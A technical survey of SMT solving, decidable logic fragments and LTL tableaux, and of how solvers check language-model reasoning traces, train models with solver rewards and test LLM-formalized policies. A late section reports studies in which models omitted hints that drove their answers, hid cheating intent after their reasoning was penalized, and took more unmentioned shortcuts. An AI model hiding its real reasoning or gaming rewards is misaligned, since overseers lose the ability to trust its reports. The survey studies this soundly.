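"Age" and "birth year" are uninterpreted functions, so the solver's only rule for them is that equal inputs give equal outputs. If the trace establishes that the applicant is Charlie, the applicant's birth year must be b, the same as Charlie's. Wilhelm Ackermann's 1954 method replaces the two birth years with plain variables and adds the condition that they are equal if the applicant is Charlie. It needs one such condition for every pair of uses of the same function. Other solvers have a separate module for equalities, which exchanges results with the arithmetic module. If a form dates from a year y after 2022 and before 2024, the arithmetic module derives y = 2023, and the equality module then derives that Charlie's age in year y is a, the age in 2023.

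### Which questions have a decision procedure

Arithmetic is linear if it multiplies variables only by fixed numbers. Quantifiers are the expressions "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most theorists expect its hardest questions to be harder than anything in NP.

| Fragment | Decidable? | Cost of deciding satisfiability | Answers that a search can always reach |
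|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | yes | NP-complete | both |
| Linear integer arithmetic with uninterpreted functions, no quantifiers | yes | NP-complete | both |
| Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | yes | at least doubly exponential time | both |
| The same with an uninterpreted predicate | no | no limit | "unsatisfiable" if every quantifier is "for all"; in general, neither |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic, no quantifiers | no | no limit | "satisfiable" |
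| First-order logic | no | no limit | "unsatisfiable" |
| Linear temporal logic | yes | PSPACE-complete | both |

Linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers is decidable because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, any formula with a solution has one whose numbers are of limited length. A solver may still run forever, depending on its method. Branch and bound, a common method, first allows fractions and then splits on a variable with a fractional value, so that x = 2.5 leads to the cases x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3. It can split forever on 1 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 2, which has no integer solution because the difference of two multiples of three is never 1 or 2, but has fractional solutions however large x and y become. Shah and colleagues use branch and bound in Sundance and accept that it may time out.

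Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that linear integer arithmetic stays decidable with quantifiers. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding it takes at least doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ). *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (2023) cites a triply exponential upper bound. According to *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014), limiting how often "for all" and "there is" alternate lowers the complexity by about one exponential, and practical applications mostly use the fragment without quantifiers.

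Presburger arithmetic becomes undecidable when we add a single uninterpreted predicate, meaning a property of numbers with no fixed meaning. Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach (2017) prove this in *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable*, even for formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all". Such a predicate is either true or false of each number, so it can be read as an infinite string of ones and zeros. Their formulas force this string to record the run of a two-counter machine, a simple machine that can carry out any computation. Each block of the string holds the current program line and both counters, and the formulas make each block follow from the one before. One more formula says that the machine never halts, so the whole set is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs forever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program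 can decide in general.

Charlie's argument uses quantified arithmetic with uninterpreted functions, so it also belongs to an undecidable fragment. The theorem only rules out a procedure that works on every formula in the fragment, and Charlie's formula is easy.

Nonlinear arithmetic has the opposite limitation to first-order logic. A program that tries whole numbers one after another will find a solution to x² = 2y² + 7, or to any other equation that has one, but if an equation has no solution, the search may never end.

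### Choosing instances of a rule

In the worked example, someone had already applied the age rule to Charlie in 2023. The rule itself covers every person and every year:

∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

The solver treats the whole rule as an atom, R. It first finds that p and R can be true while s is false, because the theory solver doesn't analyze the contents of R. It then adds the clause ¬R ∨ q, which means that if the rule holds, so does its instance for Charlie in 2023. Since R is true, q must be true too, and the conflict described above follows. Adding instances is sound because a rule about everyone entails each of its instances. For a "there is" statement, the solver introduces a new name for the individual, and it needs to do this only once.

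The rule has infinitely many instances, so the solver needs a way to choose which ones to use. Most solvers use triggers, which are patterns such as age(x, y). The solver searches for terms of that shape, finds age(charlie, 2023) in the claim, and creates the matching instance. Sundance adds matching instances in batches of up to 85, because the first few often produce a conflict that makes the rest unnecessary.

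Triggers can miss an instance that the proof needs, and they can also produce too many instances. For example, the rule that everyone is one year older the next year can be written as age(x, y + 1) = age(x, y) + 1, again with the trigger age(x, y). Matching the trigger with Charlie's age in 2023 creates a term for his age in 2024, which also matches and creates a term for 2025, and so on without end.

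Working through every instance in turn, skipping none, is a complete strategy for pure first-order logic. A refutation uses only finitely many instances, so the solver eventually reaches the ones it needs. If there is no refutation, the solver may run forever. Suppose an airline's policy requires every decision to be reviewed by a later one, and a trace concludes that some decision was overturned. The conclusion doesn't follow, but the first decision requires a second, the second requires a third, and the tableau branch grows forever without closing. The branch describes an infinite countermodel, and no finite one exists because the chain of decisions can never loop back to an earlier one. Some procedures recognize particular patterns of this kind, but none recognizes them all, because validity in first-order logic is undecidable.

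Practical solvers don't guarantee that they will find a refutation when one exists. Barrett and colleagues note that the most effective instantiation techniques are incomplete, so a solver may miss even a short refutation.

### When the solver answers "unknown"

A solver that runs out of matching instances without reaching a contradiction reports "unknown" rather than "satisfiable", because an instance it never tried might produce a contradiction. After a timeout, the checker also can't tell whether the formulas are satisfiable.

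A checker that treats "unknown" as "valid" is unsound. The search typically runs forever on steps that don't follow, like the one about the overturned decision, so the checker would approve the steps it should catch. Treating "unknown" as "not valid" keeps the checker sound but rejects some valid steps.

Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 queries from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The queries came from projects that z3 had already verified, so the right answer to each was "unsatisfiable".

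| Solver | Proved within 1 second | Proved within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| z3, producing proofs | 62.1% | 97.7% |
| Sundance | 75.4% | 90.2% |
| cvc5 | 60.7% | 95.3% |
| Alt-Ergo | 54.1% | 82.8% |

With cvc5 and a one-second limit, a checker that treated the lack of an answer as failure would have rejected 39.3% of these valid entailments. The rate should be lower for short traces, since Verus queries can run to thousands of lines. Irrelevant changes, such as renaming a variable, can also make the solver time out on an entailment it could otherwise prove.

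Quantifiers also make it harder to rule out vacuous entailment. The solver must find the premises satisfiable, which for a rule about everyone means showing that all its instances can hold together. It may therefore refute the negated conclusion quickly but return "unknown" for the premises alone. The entailment may then be vacuous, so a checker should report this combination of results separately from a full approval.

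### Grounding

If a rule concerns a known, finite list of individuals, a program can translate it into propositional logic by writing out every instance, which is called grounding. "For all" becomes a long "and", and "there is" becomes a long "or". Grounding restores the guarantee that the check will finish, since a SAT solver always stops, but a rule with k variables has n^k instances for n individuals. The rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" has three variables, so for 1,000 people it has a billion instances.

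Known facts can make most of the billion instances unnecessary. If the records list everyone's parents completely, at most 4,000 instances have a true condition, because each person has at most four grandparents. A grounding program that looks up the facts first can leave out the rest.

The list also has to be complete. Suppose we know that some passenger complained and that Ben didn't, and the list contains only Anna and Ben. After grounding, it follows that Anna complained. If there was a third passenger, the checker has wrongly approved this step, because that passenger might have been the one who complained. This risk comes from "there is" premises and "for all" conclusions. When every premise is a "for all" statement and the conclusion is about a named person, leaving people out only removes premises, so it can cause a wrong rejection but never a wrong approval.

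Checking only the individuals named in the argument is enough if the premises use only "for all", the conclusion has no quantifiers and no functions occur. Any countermodel then remains a countermodel after we remove every individual the argument doesn't name. This fails with functions, because "Charlie's mother" leads to "Charlie's mother's mother" and the list of individuals to check never ends.

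### Tableaux for statements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes an endless sequence of moments, and its atoms can change value from one moment to the next. XA means that A holds at the next moment, GA that it holds now and always afterwards, and FA that it holds now or at some later moment. "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" becomes G(c → Fr). *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a language model to translate written requirements into LTL.

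The tableau method extends to LTL with rules that separate what must hold now from what must hold later. *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux* (Reynolds, 2016) labels each node with a set of formulas that must hold at one moment. The rule for GA adds A and XGA. The rule for FA splits the branch in two, one with A, which must hold now, and one with XFA, which postpones A. When only literals and formulas beginning with X remain, the branch moves to the next moment, dropping the literals and removing one X from each of the other formulas.

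Let p mean that a claim is pending, and suppose a trace says both that the claim will always be pending and that it will eventually be settled:

```
Gp, F¬p                        first moment
├── p, XGp, ¬p     ✗           settled now, against p
└── p, XGp, XF¬p               settled later
    Gp, F¬p                    second moment
    ├── p, XGp, ¬p     ✗       settled now, against p
    └── p, XGp, XF¬p   ✗       same set as before, promise not kept
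```

Without the last cross, the branch would go on forever, postponing the settlement at every moment. A branch can also repeat and succeed. Starting from Gp alone, the set p, XGp recurs, but it contains no promise, so repeating it forever satisfies the formula. A branch therefore succeeds when a set recurs and every promise in it has been kept between the two occurrences.

A branch may need several rounds to satisfy every requirement that something eventually happen. For example, a help desk might have to answer both emails and phone calls repeatedly, returning to an idle state after each. The first round from idle to idle satisfies one requirement and the second satisfies the other, so closing the branch at the first repetition would wrongly declare the requirements contradictory. Reynolds's rule closes a branch at the third or a later appearance of a set if the latest round has satisfied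 no requirement that earlier rounds had not.

This rule guarantees termination. For a formula of length n, at most 4n different formulas can appear in the tableau, so there are at most 2^(4n) different sets of formulas. An infinite branch would therefore have to repeat some set infinitely often. Each repetition would have to fulfil a new promise, but there are only finitely many promises, so every branch is finite. Since no node has more than two children, the whole tree is also finite.

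Branches can still be exponentially long, so storing one could take exponential memory. *Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) avoids this for a similar tableau by guessing the branch one moment at a time. The procedure stores only the current set, a guess of the set that begins the loop, and the promises kept since the loop began. This takes polynomial memory, and by Walter Savitch's 1970 theorem, a systematic search can replace the guesses and still use only polynomial memory. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved a matching lower bound, so LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

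The running time can still be exponential. Reynolds's demonstration program took 0.9 seconds on a benchmark formula of length 190, with branches up to 353 moments long. On a formula of length 277 from the same collection, it took 113 seconds, with branches up to 4,353 moments long.

Combining time with arithmetic can remove the guarantee of termination. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) combines Reynolds's tableau with an SMT solver to give a semi-decision procedure, which finds a satisfying sequence if one exists but may otherwise run forever. A balance that grows every month, for example, never returns to an earlier value, so the search can't rely on repeated states. Fixed deadlines help with termination. In *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), every temporal operator covers a limited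 interval, such as "within 14 days", and each node carries a clock. Once all the intervals have passed, no temporal operators remain and the branch ends.

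## Checking a reasoning trace step by step

Amazon's policy checker tests an answer against rules stored in advance. A reasoning trace comes with no such rules. Its steps depend on the question, on documents and on unstated common knowledge, so a program that checks a trace one step at a time has to work out what each step may assume before a solver can determine whether the step follows.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

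VeriCoT, the checker by Feng and colleagues, starts with an empty set of established facts and goes through the trace in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the names that earlier steps introduced. If these are not enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times.
2. The SMT solver z3 tests whether the established facts entail the negation of the step.
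3. If they don't, z3 tests whether they entail the step itself. If they do, the step joins them.
4. If they entail neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any premise that contradicts the established facts, and z3 tests whether the rest make the step follow.
5. Optionally, a language model judges whether the source supports each premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable.

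A step can fail in three ways. It is "untranslatable" if the model finds no adequate formula, a "contradiction" if the facts entail its negation, and "ungrounded" if the proposed premises do not entail it. A trace passes only if every step passes.

Charlie's age comes from a longer example about whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023.

| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Origin |
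|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the year minus the birth year. | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | document |
| Charlie qualifies. | none needed | |

The third step follows because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. If the step had read "22 or younger", the document's rule would not have covered children aged 21 or 22, so the step would have been ungrounded.

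The age rule doesn't contradict the claim "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues write that it does. If the second step contained this claim, VeriCoT should therefore report "ungrounded". The order of the tests also matters, because z3 runs the contradiction test on the second step before VeriCoT searches for premises and adds the age rule. At that point, the established facts contain nothing about ages.

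Suppose the language model proposes a stronger premise, that a person's age equals the year minus the birth year. That makes Charlie 18, so "at most 15" is false. But the published algorithm doesn't repeat the contradiction test after adding premises, so the verdict is still "ungrounded". As printed, the algorithm then adds both the premise and the failed step to the established facts, which makes those facts inconsistent. Inconsistent facts entail the negation of any statement, so VeriCoT would report a contradiction at every later step.

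### After a failed step

VeriCoT leaves contradictory and untranslatable steps out of the established facts, but the printed algorithm keeps ungrounded ones. Keeping them stops a single gap from failing the rest of the trace, but a later "pass" may then show only that a step follows from an earlier, unsupported one.

One of the examples comes from ProofWriter, a collection of small invented rule sets. One step is the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. VeriCoT labels the step ungrounded, but it is false, because the source text contains the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog". VeriCoT missed the contradiction because it tests for contradictions using only what it has fetched so far, and it had not fetched that sentence. If a later step needed it, VeriCoT would discard the sentence for contradicting the false claim. The overall verdict would stay the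 same, because the trace has already failed, but the step-by-step feedback could mislead a model that uses it to revise the trace.

### Premises that repeat the step

Let F be the established facts, P the added premise and S the step. F and P together entail S exactly when P entails F → S. S itself always meets this condition, so adding a premise can make any step follow if the step doesn't contradict the facts. If the premise just repeats the step, the entailment test provides no further check on it.

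The repetition in Charlie's first step does no harm, because anyone can compare the premise with the question. A common-sense premise has no such text to check it against. In an example from SARA, a set of questions about US tax law, the source says only that Section 3306(c)(1) "applies to agricultural labor", but one step claims that the section covers all agricultural labor. VeriCoT supplies, as common sense, the premise that the section covers everyone who performs agricultural labor, and gives it the same formula as the claim. Whether "applies to" means "covers all" is a legal question, and passing the solver's check does not help to answer it.

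A checker could look for repetition by testing whether the premise entails the step without the established facts. If it does, the premise fails. The age rule passes because it gives a limit of 18 only when combined with Charlie's birth year. The benefits rule fails even though the document states it, so the test makes most sense for premises without a source.

Most of VeriCoT's approvals depend on added premises. The share of traces that passed rose from 3.3% in a variant of the checker without them to 45.2% with them on ProofWriter, from 2.9% to 25.3% on the biomedical collection BioASQ, and from 0.6% to 15.2% on the tax-law collection SARA. A language model rated 90.5%, 93.0% and 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable on the three datasets, respectively.

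### What the pass rates measure

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The table's figures for failing traces follow from its other columns.

| Dataset | Traces that pass | Correct answers, passing traces | Correct answers, failing traces | Correct answers, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
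| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

A passing trace is good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter but weak evidence on BioASQ. About 86 of the 340 BioASQ traces passed, and the four-point difference in accuracy between passing and failing traces amounts to three or four answers, which could be chance. Only about 56 SARA traces passed.

Feng and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of VeriCoT-approved traces with correct answers. This measures whether the final answers are correct, not whether the steps are valid. An approved trace that reaches the right answer through an invalid step therefore counts as a success. Measuring how often that happens would require labeling the individual steps.

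VeriCoT also sends its error reports back to the model, which then revises the trace. In the version without the premise judge, this raised the pass rates to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Revision mostly helped traces pass and hardly changed accuracy, which went from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA. On ProofWriter, the share of all traces that passed despite a wrong answer rose from 2.7% to 6.0%.

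In one of the published revisions, the SARA trace first failed because it contained the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT could not express a possibility. The trace passed after the model deleted the remark, though a lawyer might have wanted to see that reservation.

The other revision concerns whether drugs can enter cells through connexin hemichannels, a kind of membrane channel. VeriCoT rejected the first trace because it sent macromolecules through channels that admit nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. Feng and colleagues report that the revised trace passes, but its printed formulas contain the same conflict:

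- Hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
- Macromolecules weigh more than that.
- Channels of the type Cx43 admit macromolecules.
- Every Cx43 channel is a hemichannel.

These can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no macromolecules. The solver finds no contradiction because a statement about all macromolecules is true when none exist. The revised trace also concludes that some Cx43 channel can deliver drugs. The printed premises don't entail this, since none of them states that a Cx43 channel exists.

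### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT waits for a complete trace, by which time later steps may have built on an early mistake. LogicTrack, by Hu and colleagues, checks each step before the model writes the next. The prompt makes the model list the premises of each step, any background knowledge it uses and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and z3 tests them. The step then receives a score:

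score = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

The grounding score is 1 if the premises come from the problem and not from the claim under test, a language model accepts the background knowledge, and z3 finds the premises jointly satisfiable. Otherwise it is 0. The entailment score is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion, and 0 if they contradict it or if repeated translation attempts fail. Undecided steps get fixed partial credit α, between 0 and 1.

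LogicTrack accepts a step if its score is at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. If the two parts of the score have equal weight, an undecided step with good grounding scores ½ + α/2, so LogicTrack accepts it only if α is at least 0.6.

Hu and colleagues argue for partial credit because a step may be correct even if the solver can't verify it. This is reasonable when z3 times out, but their definition treats a timeout and a countermodel the same way, and a countermodel proves that the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises.

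When LogicTrack rejects a step, the model receives a short error report and rewrites the trace from that point, keeping the accepted steps. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack takes the candidate with the highest score and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed the check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets. These are some of the larger changes, in both directions:

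| Model | Dataset | Unverified steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SARA | 39.1% → 9.9% | 52.9% → 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | SARA | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |

With LogicTrack, the share of unverified steps fell in 52 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset and rose in three, all with Gemini. Accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine. The drop in unverified steps partly follows from the method, because LogicTrack has the model rewrite steps until they pass the checker and then counts how many pass. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it improved less consistently.

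In an experiment on SARA, grounding alone produced most of the accuracy gain, without the entailment test. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points with grounding alone and by 12.9 with the full score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.0 and 10.7 points. Adding the entailment test mainly reduced the share of unverified steps, which for Llama fell from 48.8% to 9.9%.

### Solver verdicts as training rewards

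A solver's verdicts can also guide training, most simply by selecting traces that passed as training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Claude. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with traces that passed VeriCoT's checks, but was 47.3% with randomly chosen traces.

Hu and colleagues instead trained models on traces that contain a mistake, a special marker for backtracking and then the corrected step. Llama's average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1%, more than LogicTrack achieved by checking the untrained model as it wrote. The trained models gave better answers, but the share of steps that the solver could not confirm, averaged over the eight datasets, rose from 41.7% to 43.2% for Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% for Mistral 7B. These results don't support Hu and colleagues' description of the models as having internalized the checking.

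In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) scored traces with the help of Isabelle, a proof assistant. They collected eight traces for each of about 6,000 problems and scored each trace on its final answer, on how closely its stated premises resembled the given ones, and on whether Isabelle could prove each step. They then trained models to imitate the best trace for each problem and to prefer it to the worst.

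Isabelle often could not check a step because only 39.5% of the translations had valid syntax, even though a language model had added unstated assumptions before translation. For the other translations, the score was the average probability that the language model had assigned to the words of the step. A large part of the reward meant to measure logic therefore measured the model's confidence.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the assumptions of some failed traces, using Isabelle's error messages, until the proof succeeded or the attempts ran out. This raised the share of successful proofs from 27.3% to 50.8%. In their example, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the conclusion is that a man is public speaking. The first assumption, that anyone who gives a speech is speaking, isn't enough to prove this. The model rewrote it to say that if a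 man gives a speech, he is public speaking. The new assumption just restates the step as a rule, so the training data has the same problem as VeriCoT's premises.

Training with LogicReward raised the reported average for Llama 3.1 8B from 60.4% to 71.4%, while training with scores from a conventional reward model raised it to 66.0%. But the eight dataset scores that Xu and colleagues list have plain averages of 68.9% and 67.3%, respectively, which reduces LogicReward's advantage from 5.4 points to 1.5. Hu and colleagues later tested the released LogicReward model and measured only 43.4%, below the untrained Llama's 55.1%. It scored 1.6% on one dataset with three possible answers, far below chance, so a mismatch in answer format probably explains part of the difference.

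### Valid but trivial steps

A model rewarded for valid steps can earn rewards without making progress on the puzzle. It can repeat a clue, reword an earlier conclusion or state something true of every puzzle. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards only steps that add information. A valid step is novel if the puzzle's general rules and the earlier steps don't entail it, and if it isn't equivalent to a clue. The entailment test leaves out the clues because they entail every valid step, so no step would count as novel if they were included.

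One of their puzzles has three houses, with one person in each. According to the clues, Bob lives where someone drinks tea, the tea drinker is in house 2, and Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner.

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in house 1, 2 or 3. | trivial | true under the general rules alone |
| Bob lives where someone drinks tea. | not novel | repeats a clue |
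| Bob lives in house 2. | novel | combines two clues |
| Bob does not live in house 3. | not novel | follows from the step before |
| Alice lives in house 1. | novel | uses the clue about the cat |
| Carol lives in house 3. | not novel | only house 3 is left |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. Carol's house is part of the solution, but the step gets no credit because it needs no further clue. A long case analysis that only combined earlier conclusions would get no credit either. The definition also lets a model split one deduction into several novel steps. For example, "Bob does not live in house 1" and then "Bob does not live in house 3" would both be novel if they came before "Bob lives in house 2".

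The reward combines scores for novelty and the final answer with penalties for contradictions. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, a correct answer in the right format with no credit for its steps gets 0.85, while a wrong answer with the best possible steps gets 0.60.

Ali and colleagues trained four models on ZebraLogic, a collection of such puzzles:

| Model | Reward for answers only | Solver reward without novelty | Full reward |
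|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

The figures are the shares of puzzles solved completely, and the first column gives the result for the better of two prompts. For three of the four models, solver feedback without the novelty reward gave worse results than no solver feedback. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also took more steps without the novelty reward, averaging 35.2 on the puzzles it solved, compared with 22.4 with the reward.

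The solver checks these steps against the model's own translation of the clues. It still found the output consistent in 84 of the 184 puzzles that the fully trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking got wrong.

Other projects use solver verdicts differently. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use z3 and Isabelle to label mistakes in formal problems, then train a separate model on those labels to judge steps. *Rubric as Reward* scores the validity of steps with z3 but leaves the use of premises and the completeness of the reasoning to judgment. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, a model trained with z3 scores for each step recognized 55.6% of the conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model and 38.9% for a model trained only on answers. One would hope for this result from a reward that distinguishes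 "not proved" from "false", but the percentages match 20, 15 and 14 out of 36, so the test may have been small.

### What a passed trace shows about the model

Xu and colleagues report that their training makes reasoning more "faithful". They read 100 traces with correct answers and judged the reasoning sound in 68% for their model, compared with 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. This measures the quality of the written argument. Researchers also use "faithful" in a stricter sense, for a trace that reflects the computation behind the answer. No solver can test that, because it checks only formulas made from the text.

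A logically valid trace may leave out what led the model to its answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A trace that omits the hint and argues for the same answer from the facts of the question could pass every test in this section.

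In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, also from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem without planting hints. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. The reported rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, which LogicTrack uses as translator and judge, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. A solver that checks one trace at a time can approve both arguments. Given both conclusions and the rule that two things can't each be greater than the other, it finds the contradiction.

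Training on written reasoning can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

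LogicReward and the novelty reward both score the reasoning a model writes. They target invalid or empty steps, not admissions of a shortcut, so the results from OpenAI and Google may not carry over. But the incentive is similar. A solver would normally reject the step "The hint says B, so the answer is B", even though it is honest, and a model can earn a higher score by leaving it out and writing a valid argument for B. Researchers could test whether this happens by planting hints before and after training with a solver reward and comparing how often the model mentions them in its traces.

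## Checking the rules and specifications that models write

A mistake in a policy can spoil every answer that a checker compares with it, rather than just one answer, as a mistake in a reasoning trace would. Solvers can test the rules against each other to find some of these mistakes before anyone uses the policy.

### Tests on the rules alone

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give an example from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage lists exceptions, but the language model that formalized the policy did not connect the two. Let o stand for "the flight operated", t for "the passenger travelled", b for "the airline denied the passenger boarding" and r for "a refund is due". The model wrote two separate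 rules:

- R₁: (o ∧ ¬t) → ¬r
- R₂: b → r

| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rules hold together? | R₁ ∧ R₂ | satisfiable |
| Can the boarding rule ever apply? | R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ b | satisfiable |
| Is the boarding rule redundant? | R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ | satisfiable, so it is not |
| Can both rules apply to one passenger? | R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ o ∧ ¬t ∧ b | unsatisfiable |

The two rules can hold together because an "if" rule is true whenever its condition is false. Anyone who travelled without trouble satisfies both. A test of overall consistency therefore misses the clash, and the solver finds it only by assuming both conditions at once.

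The boarding rule can apply, but only in odd cases, such as a passenger denied boarding on a flight that never operated. Suppose we add the background fact that airlines deny boarding only on flights that operate, and that a passenger denied boarding doesn't travel: b → (o ∧ ¬t). No satisfying assignment then makes b true, so the boarding rule can never apply. The policy as a whole is still satisfiable, but it now entails that the airline never denies anyone boarding.

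The obvious repair is to add the exception to R₁, which becomes (o ∧ ¬t ∧ ¬b) → ¬r. The solver then checks where the old and new versions differ, leaving out the background fact. No assignment satisfies the old version and violates the new one. Exactly one does the reverse, and it describes a passenger who was denied boarding on an operating flight, did not travel and is due a refund. The repair therefore changes only the intended case.

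Some rules have no effect. Ryanair's policy also says that passengers "may" be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. If l stands for such a delay, a translator might take "may" to leave both outcomes open and write l → (r ∨ ¬r). The negation of this formula is unsatisfiable on its own, so the formula is always true and excludes nothing.

Amazon's product runs several tests of this kind. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport* describes a report that lists rules that may conflict, groups of rules with no variables in common, and variables that no rule uses. AWS warns that a policy with conflicting rules returns `IMPOSSIBLE` for every request. This applies to rules that can never hold together, whereas the boarding clash affects only passengers to whom both rules apply. Rules with no "if" part are riskier. In an AWS example, a rule states that the employee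 is eligible for parental leave, so any question or answer that mentions not being eligible contradicts the policy.

Policies can also have gaps. Neither refund rule applies to a passenger who travelled and was not denied boarding, so the policy is satisfiable both with r and with ¬r. The solver can find such cases, but only someone who knows the airline's intentions can say whether they are mistakes. AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests* recommends looking for both gaps and conflicts when the system gives no explanation for a failed test.

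### Comparing access policies

Rules about who may open which files are already formal, so a solver can compare two versions without translation from English. In AWS's access policies, each statement allows or denies certain actions, and a request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) turns two policies into formulas P₁ and P₂ and checks whether P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ and P₂ ∧ ¬P₁ are satisfiable. If neither is, the policies are equivalent. If only P₂ ∧ ¬P₁ is, P₂ is more permissive.

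The collection contains 587 policies, made by altering 41 originals from user forums. The solver found that 41 of the 587 allow no requests at all. Of the other 546, 302 were more permissive than their originals, 48 were less permissive and 126 were equivalent. In 44 cases each version allowed something that the other didn't, and 26 comparisons timed out. A program made the alterations, so these figures don't show how often people loosen a policy by accident.

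An administrator who learns only that a policy is "more permissive" still doesn't know what has changed. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, therefore computes an exact pattern for the file names that a policy allows. These patterns can be long (one had more than 4,000 characters), so a language model writes a shorter version. The tool then counts how many strings, up to a fixed length, match both patterns, and it returns the exact pattern if the overlap is too small. For the AWS policies, 497 of the 546 short patterns matched their exact patterns perfectly, while 27 had almost no overlap with theirs.

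In a user study, 41 people compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. When they read the raw policies, 39% correctly answered that nobody had lost access, compared with 93% when they used the tool. Everyone saw the raw policies first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the figure to at most about 70%.

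Language models were unreliable at the same work. Reasoning models predicted 59.1% to 67.9% of access decisions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When models without extended reasoning explained a policy and then rebuilt it from their explanation, the result was equivalent to the original at most 45.8% of the time.

### How Amazon's policy checker works

A policy written in English must be translated into logic before any of these tests can run. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate the policy once, in advance, and then translate each answer as it arrives. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues described the method in November 2025. The results reported here come from a later version of the paper, by An and colleagues.

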